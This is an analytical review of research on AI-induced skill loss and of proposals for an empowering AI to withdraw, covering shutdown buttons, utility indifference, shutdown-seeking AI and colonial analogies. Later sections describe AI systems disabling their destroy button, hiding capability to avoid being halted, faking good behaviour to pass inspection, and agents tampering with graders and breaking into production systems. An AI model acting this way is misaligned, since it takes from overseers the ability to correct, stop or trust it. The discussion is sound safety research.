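Trials can't measure the effects of years of ordinary AI use, so other researchers have looked for them in existing records. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph, which are much harder to give to one. If students' performance were changing for some reason unrelated to AI, it should have changed similarly on both kinds of problem.

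In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The drop was 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. On a separate placement test, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

Students also seem to have remembered less. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who previously had a 70% chance would now have about a 64% chance. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, so a college that relied on those tests would have thought its students were getting better at maths.

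The contrast between supervised and unsupervised tests is hard to explain without AI, but the evidence on memory is much weaker than the evidence on time. The memory result is based on 6,698 answers, and the fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues also didn't observe anyone using AI or follow the same students from homework to test.

These results are compatible with the gains at Middlebury, where AI barely changed how long students worked. AI could help students learn more per minute and still leave them knowing less because they study for fewer minutes. If learning is proportional to time, a student who cuts study time by 27% must learn about 37% more per minute to learn the same amount. Trials that give both groups the same amount of time can't measure this effect.

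Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for habits that AI use might encourage, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among most users, a one-standard-deviation increase in this pattern was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a reduction of roughly 6% of the average gain. The pattern had no clear link to rating gains among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of those contests, showing more of this pattern in practice beforehand was associated with higher team scores.

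Yao's explanation is that people who use AI to practise better qualify for such contests, while people who use it to avoid practice rarely do. That is reasonable, but programmers also solve problems at the first attempt as they become more skilled. The change in habits didn't closely match the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Codeforces also doesn't enforce a ban on AI in its own contests, so its ratings aren't a reliable measure of unaided ability.

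The colonoscopy study is closest to the case of the water board's engineers, because the doctors already had the skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. According to Yao's summary, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before their hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, or in about six fewer patients per hundred.

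If AI caused that entire fall, the loss would be serious. But nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI, so changes in their patients or workload could also have contributed. The figures cover only examinations without AI, so they are a reason to worry about what happens when the system is unavailable, but they don't show that patients as a whole were worse off.

### Why usage data can't settle the question

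AI companies have records of how millions of people use their systems, but almost none of how well those people do without them. Fan calls this the "stock–formation gap". The usage records mostly show people using skills they already have (the stock), while controlled trials measure whether people are acquiring new ones (formation). The trials Fan reviews had at most about 1,200 participants, whereas one set of usage data came from more than four million conversations.

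To see what is missing, let K₀ be what a person can do alone at the start and K₁ what they can do alone after a period of using AI. The change in unaided ability is

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

A company can see the request and the finished work, but not K₀ or K₁. In one dataset of 574,740 student conversations, about 47% were direct requests for a result with little further discussion. Some of those students may have been avoiding the work they most needed to practise and others formatting a bibliography, but the records look much the same in both cases.

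Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations has the same limit. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. Milder risks were much more common in some areas, and about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages to send word for word, and a few later regretted sending messages that didn't sound like them.

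These low rates are reassuring about the harms that Sharma and colleagues looked for, but they don't measure whether people are losing skills. The researchers looked at single conversations and deliberately defined disempowerment by what happens to people rather than what they can do. They would count someone who lets AI write a public comment that misstates her views as disempowered, even if she could still write a better one herself, but they might never count a programmer who gradually forgets how to debug.

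People's own ratings are also a poor guide to what they can do without assistance. At Middlebury, students who had AI and those who didn't rated their knowledge about equally, though the AI group did better on the test. In the Othello study, people who had used the coach felt more successful when playing alone than those who never had it, though they played no better.

Fan proposes linking people's AI conversations, with their consent, to later tests that they take alone. Researchers would randomly assign people to receive answers, hints or feedback, and some tests would come after a delay and include unfamiliar problems. In an earlier attempt with existing data, Fan looked at 181 students whose assignment scores with AI were well above their supervised exam scores. But the exams also differed from the assignments in format, timing and how much they counted. Those differences could also explain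 the gap, which is why the proposed tests need careful design.

Such a study would need to be large. With 26 people in each group, as in Shen and Tamkin's trial, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or more. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, they need about 400 people per group, and for 0.1 they need about 1,600. Small trials that find a clear effect therefore tend to overestimate it. Several companies already offer a "learning mode" that gives hints, an obvious thing to test, but Fan found no public evaluation up to mid-2026 of whether any of these modes helps people learn.

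### Whether the losses last and whether they matter

Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin tested people immediately, so their trials can't show whether the losses last. The best evidence that losses can last comes from Barcaui (2025), who gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they studied. According to Fan, those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. Gains can also last. The students at Middlebury kept about half of theirs for a week.

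A loss that lasts for weeks may still be easy to reverse. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shen and Tamkin checked how quickly the AI users caught up once they practised alone. Losing the skill would be only a nuisance if the board's engineers could relearn the gates in a weekend, but if relearning took two years, a storm would arrive before they had finished.

Not every lost skill is worth keeping. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when sailors who have GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. An adult who forgets how to subtract fractions is in much the same position, though Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra. Losing the ability to find errors in code matters more, because people need it to check AI's work, as Anthropic, where Tamkin works, points out in its summary of the trial. Doctors also need to be able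 to find growths in a bowel themselves, at least while they sometimes work without AI or have to check what it reports.

A loss of persistence would matter in almost any subject, because people who give up quickly learn less. But the evidence for such a loss is mixed, and in Liu and colleagues' second experiment the extra skipping came mostly from people who had asked for answers.

The trials give good reason to doubt that AI should hand complete answers to people who are supposed to be learning. They are much weaker evidence against finishing tasks in general, because in nearly all of them the people without AI did the work themselves and so got the practice. At work, the alternative to using AI is often to give the task to somebody else. A fifth of American workers now delegate to AI tasks that they used to give to other people. A manager who has AI translate a contract that she would once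 have sent to a translator loses no practice. The translator may lose a good deal, but testing the manager would not measure that loss.

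## The case for withdrawal, and why empowerment alone does not produce it

In the trials, researchers took the AI away. The withdrawal standard asks a system to take itself away, once people can manage without it.

The case for withdrawal starts from gradual disempowerment. Most proposals for preventing it would slow AI down or strengthen human oversight. Supporters of withdrawal instead ask what a well-aligned superintelligence would want, and answer that it would want people to become lastingly able to govern themselves. On this view, dependence is a failure even if every task gets done, and the best thing such a system can do with its power is make itself unnecessary. It would withdraw because of its own values, without being forced. A rough comparison is the bodhisattva of Buddhist tradition, who stays in the world only while others need help.

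The case for withdrawal goes a step further than the case for unaided ability. If System B stayed on after teaching the water board's engineers everything they needed, nobody would depend on it, so the argument from dependence would give it no reason to leave. Supporters of withdrawal have to show either that a system that stays will make people dependent again, or that its presence harms them in some way even if they keep their skills. Both claims are plausible for a superintelligence, but not for a spelling checker.

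### When a community can run itself

An AI system that is meant to withdraw needs some way to tell when to do so. Judging people one by one would be difficult, and they could learn to give the right answers. Supporters of withdrawal therefore look at institutions, and borrow from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. She found communities that had looked after such resources for centuries, though many economists had expected users to ruin them unless a government or a private owner took control. Farmers around Valencia in Spain, for example, still take disputes over irrigation water to a court they elect from among themselves.

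In 1990 Ostrom listed eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. For farmers who share the water board's irrigation supply, they would look roughly like this:

- Everyone knows who may use the water, and which water the rules cover.
- The rules suit local conditions, and farmers who get more water contribute more to the upkeep.
- Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
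- The people who check water use are farmers themselves or answer to the farmers.
- A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated offences bring larger ones.
- Farmers can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Outside authorities let the farmers make their own rules.
- In a large river system, local groups belong to wider bodies that handle wider problems.

On this view, a system should retreat when communities settle their own conflicts, manage their own resources, keep people taking part, and would carry on without outside coordination. Enough communities must reach this point to keep the wider society stable, but not all of them have to.

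A valley could appear to have most of these features and still not be ready for System A to leave. If System A measured every farmer's water use and calculated every fine, the valley would have monitoring and penalties, but it would lose both when the system left. The feature about outside authorities is even harder to meet, because a superintelligence is itself an outside authority. As long as it is prepared to overrule the farmers, their right to make rules depends on its permission. The valley can't fully meet that condition until the system has given up some of its power.

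Ostrom's list describes arrangements that lasted, and Ostrom stopped short of calling the features necessary. Most of the cases involved fairly small groups sharing one resource, such as an irrigation canal, so the list may not apply to a world economy. It is a good guide to whether people can make and enforce rules together, but an AI system would have to check their technical skills separately, because farmers who share water fairly may still be unable to forecast a flood.

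### A nanny that leaves and rules that stay

The idea of a powerful AI with a temporary job is older than the current debate. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) imagined a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and a huge number of robots. It would block dangerous technologies while people worked out how to reach a good Singularity (runaway growth in machine intelligence). Goertzel chose the name because a nanny "watches over children while they grow up, and then goes away".

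The AI Nanny fits its name only loosely, because its instructions tell it to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. People would exchange one guardian for another. The date also has little to do with whether people have matured. If researchers solved the problem after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, and if they hadn't solved it after 200, Goertzel suggests that they might launch the Nanny again. People couldn't easily dismiss it early either. Goertzel's only reply to the worry that someone might find a fatal flaw after the launch is "Oops". A later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever.

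Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) gives a better reason for a powerful helper to step back. Suppose an AI ensures that a woman has at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her the missing $250. She seems to have earned 99.975% of the money herself. But if she were going to do nothing all year, the AI would have predicted that too and given her the whole million. She would have ended up with $1,000,000 either way, so her work only reduced the amount the AI gave her.

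Now suppose that the AI gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does, and she earns $999,750 on top. The two policies are

topping up: total = the larger of $1,000,000 and her earnings

flat gift: total = $1,000,000 + her earnings

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large, but it leaves more up to her, because every dollar she earns adds a dollar to what she has. One objection is that the value of her work then depends on the details of how the AI thinks. A reader replied that the value depends only on what the AI would have done if she had worked less, which seems right.

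The same thing could happen to people who have kept all their skills. If a system rescues the reservoirs whenever the engineers make a mistake, the towns get the same water however well the engineers do their jobs. Most people would welcome being rescued in a flood, but fewer would want it for every decision they make, which is a drawback of having a superintelligence always ready to intervene.

Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that the AI should leave, though. The essay compares the AI to a legal system in which judges follow precedent, so people can predict the law and plan around it. An AI might similarly give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to shape their own lives. When a reader worried that rules good enough for this would be too complicated to follow, Yudkowsky answered that people need to understand the rules but not the process that produced them. Under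 this plan the AI stops deciding case by case, but its rules stay, and presumably so does whatever enforces them.

### Why an empowering system stays

An empowerment objective rewards growth in what people can do, but it normally counts what they can do with the system's help, so it can penalize withdrawal. The board has 4 bits of empowerment while System A runs and 1 bit if it leaves, so leaving would sharply lower the score. Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment measure also includes the system's help, because it calculates people's chances of reaching their goals from what both they and the system will do.

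Teaching people doesn't remove the incentive to stay. A system that stays can always choose to do nothing, so in most cases

best score from staying ≥ score from leaving

The two sides would be equal if the engineers became as good as the system at everything, but staying would score higher if the system could still help them with even one small job. The inequality fails only when the system does harm just by being there, for instance because the engineers stop practising when they know it could step in.

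Heitzig and Potham expect their kind of system to get "out of the way", and a small experiment in their 2025 paper shows what this can mean in practice. A simulated person stood behind a locked door, and a robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. Training rewarded the robot only for increasing the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move aside. It moved because it was blocking the doorway, which falls far short of withdrawing altogether. If there had been a second locked door, the same reward would have given it good reason to stay.

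### The pause button and the destroy button

A system that wouldn't leave by itself might still let people remove it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* examines this in a model with two buttons. One pauses the system, which people can later restart, and the other destroys it. The system decides which buttons work.

A working pause or destroy button adds to people's power, because they might want to pause or destroy the system. If they use the button, they lose the system's help for a while or forever. According to the paper's Proposition 10, for most settings, the system will let people pause it but will disable the destroy button. It will also disable the pause button if it expects people to pause it very often, or if they would lose too much while it was off.

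In the paper's numerical case, a person has a power of 100 with the system and 90 without it, and the system discounts the future at 0.99 per step. With the settings for inequality aversion at 1, the equations imply that it keeps the pause button working when

0.99 × *p* < (*x* + 1) / (*y* × (*y* − *x*))

where *y* is the person's power with the system, *x* is their power without it, and *p* is the chance that they will have it paused at any given step. The right-hand side is 91/1,000, so *p* must be below about 9%, which agrees with the paper's figure of roughly 1/11.

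That figure is correct only if 100 and 90 are numbers of attainable goals. The paper describes them as bits, but 100 bits would mean 1,024 times as many goals as 90 bits, and the limit would then fall to about 0.1%. An earlier version of the example in Heitzig and Potham counts goals, so that is the more sensible reading. Using counts, and assuming for the destroy button that people rarely pause the system, the equations give these limits:

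| Power without the system (100 with it) | Pause button works if its expected use is below | Destroy button works if its expected use is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% of steps | 0.01% of steps |
| 90 | 9% of steps | 0.08% of steps |
| 100 | Always works | 1% of steps |

The limits for the destroy button are so low because its effects last. With a discount factor of 0.99, the whole future counts as much as about 100 steps. In the middle row, the button adds one goal per step, but pressing it removes about 12 goals per step from then on, or about 1,200 in all. The system therefore accepts the button only if people will press it less often than about once in 1,200 steps.

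The table shows that this system more readily lets people switch it off when they can do more on their own. That helps people keep control of AI, but it also means that a system that has made people dependent becomes harder to remove just when they might have most reason to worry about it.

In the last row, the system still disables the destroy button if it expects people to press it in more than 1% of steps, even though they lose nothing else when the system is destroyed. Pressing the button uses up the option of pressing it later. The objective counts that as a loss of power, which is the same mistake as giving a couple a lower score because they have had the child they wanted.

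### Planning for the system's own failure

Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing dependence by making the system plan as if it had some chance of breaking down at every step, so that its score includes futures in which people have to cope alone. The appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* recommends a chance greater than 1 minus the discount factor, or more than 1% per step for a discount factor of 0.99. With a much smaller chance, most breakdowns would barely affect the score because they would come so late. At 1%, about half of the future, weighted by the discount, comes after the breakdown.

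The water board shows how this works if we simplify the objective and just add up discounted bits. Suppose a system breaks down with probability *f* at each step and never returns. With System A, the board has 1 bit at every step and 3 more while the system works. With System B, it always has 3 bits. The scores are

System A = 1 / 0.01 + 3 / (0.01 + 0.99*f*)

System B = 3 / 0.01 = 300

| Chance of breakdown per step | System A | System B |
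|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 373 | 300 |
| 0.5% | 301 | 300 |
| 1% | 251 | 300 |
| 5% | 150 | 300 |

System B overtakes System A when the chance passes about 0.5%. Heitzig and Potham's full formula gives extra weight to times when people have little power, so with its inequality settings at 1, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. Both calculations slightly undervalue System A, because they assume that the engineers would have lost their skills even if System A broke down on the first day.

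So the hedge can turn a system that replaces the engineers into one that teaches them. It doesn't give the system a reason to leave. Suppose a combined system has finished System B's lessons and can also do some of System A's delicate work without spoiling the engineers' skills. The board then has 4 bits with the system and 3 without it. If it leaves, the score is 300. If it stays, the score is higher by

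1 / (0.01 + 0.99*f*)

which is about 50 when *f* is 1%. Raising *f* makes this bonus smaller, but it never becomes negative. The system will prepare the board for its absence and then stay until it breaks down. Many boards would be delighted with that, since their engineers would stay in practice and they would get the extra bit as well.

### Preparing people, accepting removal and leaving

A system might prepare people for its absence, accept removal when they ask, or leave without anyone asking. These are separate properties, and each needs something different in the objective.

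A system will prepare people for its absence only if its objective includes what they can do without it. The breakdown hedge is one way to include this, and training the system on later tests of unaided ability is another. The hedge is awkward for a very reliable system, which would have to plan around a chance of failure that it could detect was too high.

A system will accept removal only if it expects to score no worse when people switch it off. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues proposed "utility indifference", in which designers adjust the system's score so that it expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. If the system expects a score of 350 if it stays on and 300 if it is shut down, they could add 50 to its score after a shutdown. Adding less would leave it with a reason to stop people pressing the button, and adding more would give it a reason to get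 them to press it.

This balance is hard to achieve. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even to their own detriment. The abstract of an earlier version adds that more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so. This is a problem for systems that teach, because the benefits of teaching come later and only a patient system will wait for them. In the two-button example, with a power of 100 with the system and 90 without it, making the system more patient by raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the limit for the destroy button from about 0.9% of steps to 0.08%.

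A system will leave unprompted only if its objective scores leaving lower than staying until people are ready, and higher afterwards. One simple way to do this is to subtract a penalty, say 1.5 bits, for each step the system is present. The board starts with 2 bits of its own, so a system that raises this to 4 adds 2 bits, which is more than the penalty, and should stay. Once the engineers can manage 3 bits alone, the system adds only 1 bit and should go. The penalty could represent the loss of control in Yudkowsky's million-dollar example. But nobody knows how large that loss is, and the result depends heavily on the number. If the penalty were below 1 bit, the system would never leave, and if it were large enough, the system would leave before it had finished the lessons.

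In their appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest another idea that might produce withdrawal, though only as a hedge. The system could assume that it may one day become corrupted and start reducing people's power, which it couldn't do if it had already left. Suppose the combined system gives the board 4 bits until it goes wrong, and the board has 0 bits from then on. If the chance of its going wrong is 0.5% per step, staying permanently is worth about 268. Leaving is worth 200 while the board has only 2 bits of its own and 300 once it has 3, so the system stays until it has taught the engineers and then leaves.

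Supporters of withdrawal want this outcome, but the system leaves because it estimates that it could become corrupted. In this example it would never leave if it put the chance of corruption below about 0.3%. It might also lower the risk in other ways, such as asking for more frequent inspections, which might well be better for the board than losing its help. The idea also offers no protection from a system that has already gone wrong, because that system would have no reason to leave.

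### A system that only wants to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose getting a system that leaves much more directly, by making shutdown its only final goal. To make it useful, designers would block it from shutting down until it had done some work. For instance, they might keep the shutdown button in a safe with a coded lock and open the safe in exchange for finished tasks. If the AI secretly learned to hack, it would use the skill to open the safe and switch itself off, which would alert its designers that it had become dangerous.

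The goal also avoids the trouble with Mickey Mouse's broomstick, which kept adding water because it could never be sure that the cauldron was full. An AI that has shut down can't keep checking, and Goldstein and Robinson point out that it probably can't believe it has shut down when it hasn't. But a system told to leave "when people are ready" could go on testing them forever, because its confidence that they are ready would never quite reach 100%. Designers would have to tell it what level of confidence is enough.

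A shutdown-seeking AI has the opposite fault, because its goal is to shut down whether or not anyone is ready. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a very capable one might shut down at once without doing any work. They consider this a safe failure, since designers can improve the barriers and try again. But a shutdown is harmless only if nobody is relying on the system, so their view is reasonable in a laboratory and much less reasonable at a dam during a flood.

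The AI might also misbehave to make people switch it off, for example by drawing disturbing animals when asked for cute ones. Goldstein and Robinson suggest a slow shutdown that first cuts the AI's computing power until it can do very little, so that doing the work properly would get it switched off sooner. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development and giving the finished products other goals, though those products would then not switch themselves off if they became dangerous.

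The board could make the safe serve the withdrawal standard by opening it only after the engineers had run the dam for a season without help. The AI would then have a strong reason to teach the engineers, but an equally strong reason to get the board to choose an easy season, to train the engineers only for that test, or to build a second AI that secretly did the work for them. An empowering system that scores more by staying has no reason to cheat in these ways, but it might never judge the engineers ready.

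## Who decides that people are ready, and what follows if the system leaves

A system meant to empower people is a poor judge of whether the water board's engineers can manage alone if it scores higher by staying. The other possible judges have interests too. The supplier loses a customer when the system leaves, the engineers may want their authority back, and people living below the dam mainly want to avoid a flood. Even a judge with nothing at stake has to decide how confident to be in the engineers before the system leaves.

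### How sure is sure enough

The system can leave when people aren't ready, which costs L, or stay when they are, which costs D. If P is the probability that they are ready, the expected costs are

leaving = (1 − P) × L

staying = P × D

Leaving has the lower expected cost when

P > L / (L + D)

Suppose a flood nobody can manage would do the valley 9 units of harm and needless supervision would do 1. The system should then leave once people are more than 90% likely to be ready. If needless supervision did 3 units of harm, the threshold would fall to 75%. A judge who sets D, the harm from needless supervision, at zero would require certainty that people are ready, and so would never let the system leave.

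People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about the verdict. Someone whose house stands below the dam might put L at 99, which gives a threshold of 99%. An engineer who hates working under a machine might put D at 6, which gives 60%. Experts can only estimate P, which doesn't settle whether people are ready.

The estimate depends heavily on how hard the test is, so whoever chooses the test has nearly as much influence as whoever announces the result. Suppose the board starts out 50% sure that the crew is ready. A ready crew always gets through a season alone, and an unready crew gets through an ordinary season 80% of the time, because nothing much happens. The board would need to see ten ordinary seasons without an accident to be more than 90% sure. But if a ready crew would always pass a realistic flood drill and an unready crew would pass only one time in ten, a single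 successful drill would make the board 91% sure.

### Rulers who judged their own subjects

Governments have a bad record of judging whether whole peoples are ready to govern themselves. John Stuart Mill accepts in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that some peoples may need a government of "leading-strings", the reins that once held up toddlers, but only to train them "to walk alone". He also warns that a government can bring a people through one stage of progress in a way that leaves them unfit for the next. System A does something similar when it improves harvests while the engineers forget how to set the gates.

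Mill's chapter *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State* applies this standard to the British Empire. Mill argues that foreign rule is legitimate if it does the most to help the subject people advance, and he calls rulers who don't even aim at this "selfish usurpers". He thought Canada and Australia were ready to govern themselves and that India was still far from it.

This came with no test, date or independent judge, so it was less strict than it sounds. Mill had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. India did not become independent until 1947. Ranking peoples by civilisation was also a prejudice, since Indians had run states, courts and irrigation systems for many centuries before the company arrived.

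Mill saw that foreign rulers judge badly because they depend on local informants and tend to trust the people who submit to them most readily. An AI system could make the same mistake if it took agreement with its advice as a sign of good judgement.

After the First World War, the victors wrote a similar idea into international law. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* placed former German and Ottoman territories, known as mandates, under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations". For some Ottoman communities, this would last until they could "stand alone", but the article gave no test for this. It set no end point for the other territories. Each ruling power wrote an annual report on its own territory, and a commission examined the reports and advised the League's Council.

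Iraq was the only one of the fourteen mandates to become independent while the League was in charge, according to the Wilson Center's *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932*. Britain, which ruled Iraq, announced in 1929 that it would recommend the country for League membership in 1932. *The Proposed Termination of the Iraq Mandate* calls it an "unusual spectacle" for a great power to be persuading a sceptical outside body that its subjects were ready. Britain had less to lose by leaving than it seemed, because it had arranged to keep important economic concessions and military rights.

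Ten months after independence, Iraqi soldiers killed hundreds of Assyrian villagers. In 1941 British troops invaded the country again. The bad exit mainly harmed a minority that had little influence over the decision. Britain had never really given up the ability to return.

The mandates suggest that a judge with a stake in the outcome can err in either direction. Rulers who gained from staying judged their subjects unready, and a ruler that could leave and still keep what it wanted judged its subjects ready. An AI company might likewise keep a profitable assistant running too long, or declare pupils ready to study alone because their AI tutor is losing money.

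### Leaving by date and leaving by benchmark

With a fixed deadline, nobody has to judge whether people are ready, but governments often abandon deadlines. The NATO-led force that entered Bosnia in December 1995 was due to leave after a year. A successor force stayed on with a new deadline, but President Clinton replaced that deadline with benchmarks before the date arrived. NATO handed over to European Union troops only in 2004. Bosnia also has an international High Representative, who can impose laws and dismiss officials. In 2008 the governments overseeing the peace agreed on five objectives and two conditions for closing that office, and it was still open in 2025.

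The United Nations ended its peacekeeping mission in East Timor in May 2005, on a date set a year earlier. About a year later, fighting between parts of the army and the police drove roughly 150,000 people from their homes. Foreign troops came back, followed by a new UN mission.

Two cases can't show which method works better on average, but they show how each can fail. A fixed date takes no account of whether people are ready, while benchmarks do but let anyone who can stop people meeting them veto the withdrawal. Local politicians who would rather leave unpopular decisions to a foreign official, for example, have little reason to help close that official's office. A compromise would be for the system to leave on a set date unless someone other than the system or its supplier makes the case for an extension.

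The comparison between AI and colonial rule fails in several ways. Foreign officials were no cleverer than the people they ruled, though they claimed to be as an excuse for ruling. A superintelligence would be more capable than people, and schooling would not close the gap, so being ready can't mean being its equal. People also ran the world without AI until very recently, which is better evidence of readiness than any exam, at least until their skills fade or their towns grow to depend on the system. The board can also switch System A off for a month to see what happens, which nobody could do with an empire.

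### When the judge is paid to wait

Suppose a supplier cares about the valley's losses exactly as much as the valley does, but also earns *r* if the system stays. The threshold for leaving rises to

(L + *r*) / (L + D)

With L at 9 and D at 1, an income of 0.5 raises the threshold from 90% to 95%. An income of 1 raises it to 100%, so even this unusually kind supplier would never recommend leaving.

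The evidence that this affects AI products is indirect. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave higher ratings to the conversations that most risked distorting their judgement, so a company could lose customers by making such conversations rarer. Driving schools, however, can make a living from customers who leave, because new learners arrive every year and ask their friends which school got them through the test. An AI company could likewise charge for teaching people to do something unaided, as shown by a test. But few customers will ever be finished with a general-purpose assistant, so a subscription is the more natural way to charge for one.

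People who want to keep a system's help may also hide what they can do. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, proves a result of this kind about AI. If people would halt any AI that they knew to be highly capable, capable systems have a reason to hide their ability, whether or not they mean any harm. In the simplest terms, hiding pays when

cost of hiding < chance of escaping detection × value of carrying on

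The same reasoning applies to a valley that gets System A at a subsidised price. Suppose the help is worth 10, pretending to need it costs 3, and inspectors catch half of all pretenders. Pretending then gains 5 on average, or 2 after subtracting the cost. Mohseni concludes that people shouldn't base the decision to halt an AI on capability alone. Basing the decision to withdraw help on a single test of skill would be equally unwise.

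Harsher penalties don't necessarily make AI systems behave better. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models systems that can serve people, serve themselves, fake good behaviour or escape inspection. In its example, good behaviour reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking it by 15% and escaping by 20%, and inspectors misjudge one case in ten. Well-behaved systems grow fastest only if the penalty for failing inspection is between about 12% and 56% of growth. If the penalty is lower, openly selfish systems grow fastest. Systems that fake good behaviour do best when it is higher, because inspectors still penalise some well-behaved systems by mistake.

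AI systems already attack the tests people set them. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If a system's future depended on the engineers' exam results, people would need to watch it closely, whether it wanted to stay or leave.

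### Freedom by permission

Cost is only one reason to want a powerful system to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if freedom means nobody interferes with you, a slave whose benevolent master leaves him alone is fairly free. Republican philosophers, named after the Roman republic rather than any modern party, find that conclusion absurd.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) holds that one agent dominates another's choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, lying about it or threatening to do any of these. An employee whose boss could fire her for her political views, but chooses not to, can express them only with the boss's permission. To be free, she needs protection that doesn't depend on the boss's goodwill.

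*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) concludes that, on this view, even a perfectly kind superintelligence would dominate people if they had no effective control over it. It adds that a legal right to overrule the system isn't enough. The people who hold the right must also be able to use it, which is another reason to keep the board's engineers in practice.

A system that has stopped acting but could return whenever it chose has therefore not fully withdrawn. People would run their own affairs, but only while it let them. They might also start to guess what would bring it back, and avoid it. It is harder to say how much protection would be enough. Pettit thinks people need enough security to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which is less than an absolute guarantee, and social pressure can provide some of it. But social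 pressure works on rich neighbours because they need other people's respect, and a superintelligence might not.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that the ideal is impossible even among humans, because a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any one citizen. Lovett and Pettit (2019) reject this argument in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. Republicans can answer that neighbours who could gang up on someone, but haven't organised, aren't yet an agent with power over that person. This is reasonable for neighbours, but it doesn't cover a superintelligence on standby, which is already organised and could act at once.

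Deleting every copy of the system would remove its power to return, but people would also lose its help permanently. If a copy were locked away instead, whoever controlled access to it would have the power to bring it back. That person would be easier to outvote than a superintelligence, but might be less kind.

### What people would lose

If one well-behaved AI system withdraws on principle, others will remain, and one with worse aims and no intention of leaving could take its place. This is a serious objection to withdrawal by a single company's product. The objection would be weaker if every powerful system withdrew together, but nobody knows how to arrange that.

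Some dangers also need constant defence. Attackers can use AI to search the dam's control software for weaknesses around the clock, and a defender that stops looking will eventually lose. People may become very good at security without ever matching the speed of such attacks. The same could be true of engineered diseases, where a few days' delay may affect how many people die.

Newcomers always need help. If a tenth of the board's engineers leave each year, only about one in eight of those who passed the readiness test will still be there after 20 years. The board's way of training people therefore has to be ready, which is one reason to judge communities by Ostrom's conditions instead of testing individuals. Some people will also need help all their lives. For a blind man who uses AI to read his post, the AI is more like the hearing aid than the plaster cast, and he has no reason to want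 it to withdraw.

More people may also die if the system leaves, even when those who relied on it can cope. Suppose a medical system prevents 1,000 deaths a year that good doctors working alone would not. If it leaves, 1,000 more patients will die each year, even if the doctors are perfectly ready to run their hospitals. This loss replaces the supplier's income *r* in the formula for the threshold, and if it is larger than D, the system should stay however ready people are. Unlike the supplier's income, this benefit goes to patients, so a judge has good reason to count it.

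These are strong reasons to keep AI's help, but weaker reasons to keep its power to overrule people. A system can prevent the 1,000 deaths without running the hospital, or read the blind man's letters without answering them. Defence is the hardest case, because a system fast enough to stop an attack may have to act before anyone can approve its response.

### Whether mutual need protects people

If AI systems stay, they might treat people well because they need them. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species a mutualism, and Mohseni uses bargaining theory to ask how long one between humans and AI would last. In the model, the two sides divide a fixed stock of resources. A quantity θ measures how much of its output the AI could produce without people, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only to keep its own output up,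 so it never gives them more than a share of

1 − θ

If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need only a quarter of them to live as well as they did before AI. The AI might agree to that share while θ is below 75%, but at 80% it would offer at most a fifth. It may offer less even when θ is low, because a strong bargainer need only give people enough to keep them working. The limit depends on how well the AI can do without people, not on how capable it is.

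People also have leverage if they can make the AI worse off when bargaining fails, but a given loss matters less as the AI's output grows. And only those who control something the AI can't get elsewhere have leverage. A company that makes irreplaceable chips may do well for a long time, while millions of interchangeable workers bid one another's pay down. Once people have no leverage, only an AI that cares about them will keep them as well off as before.

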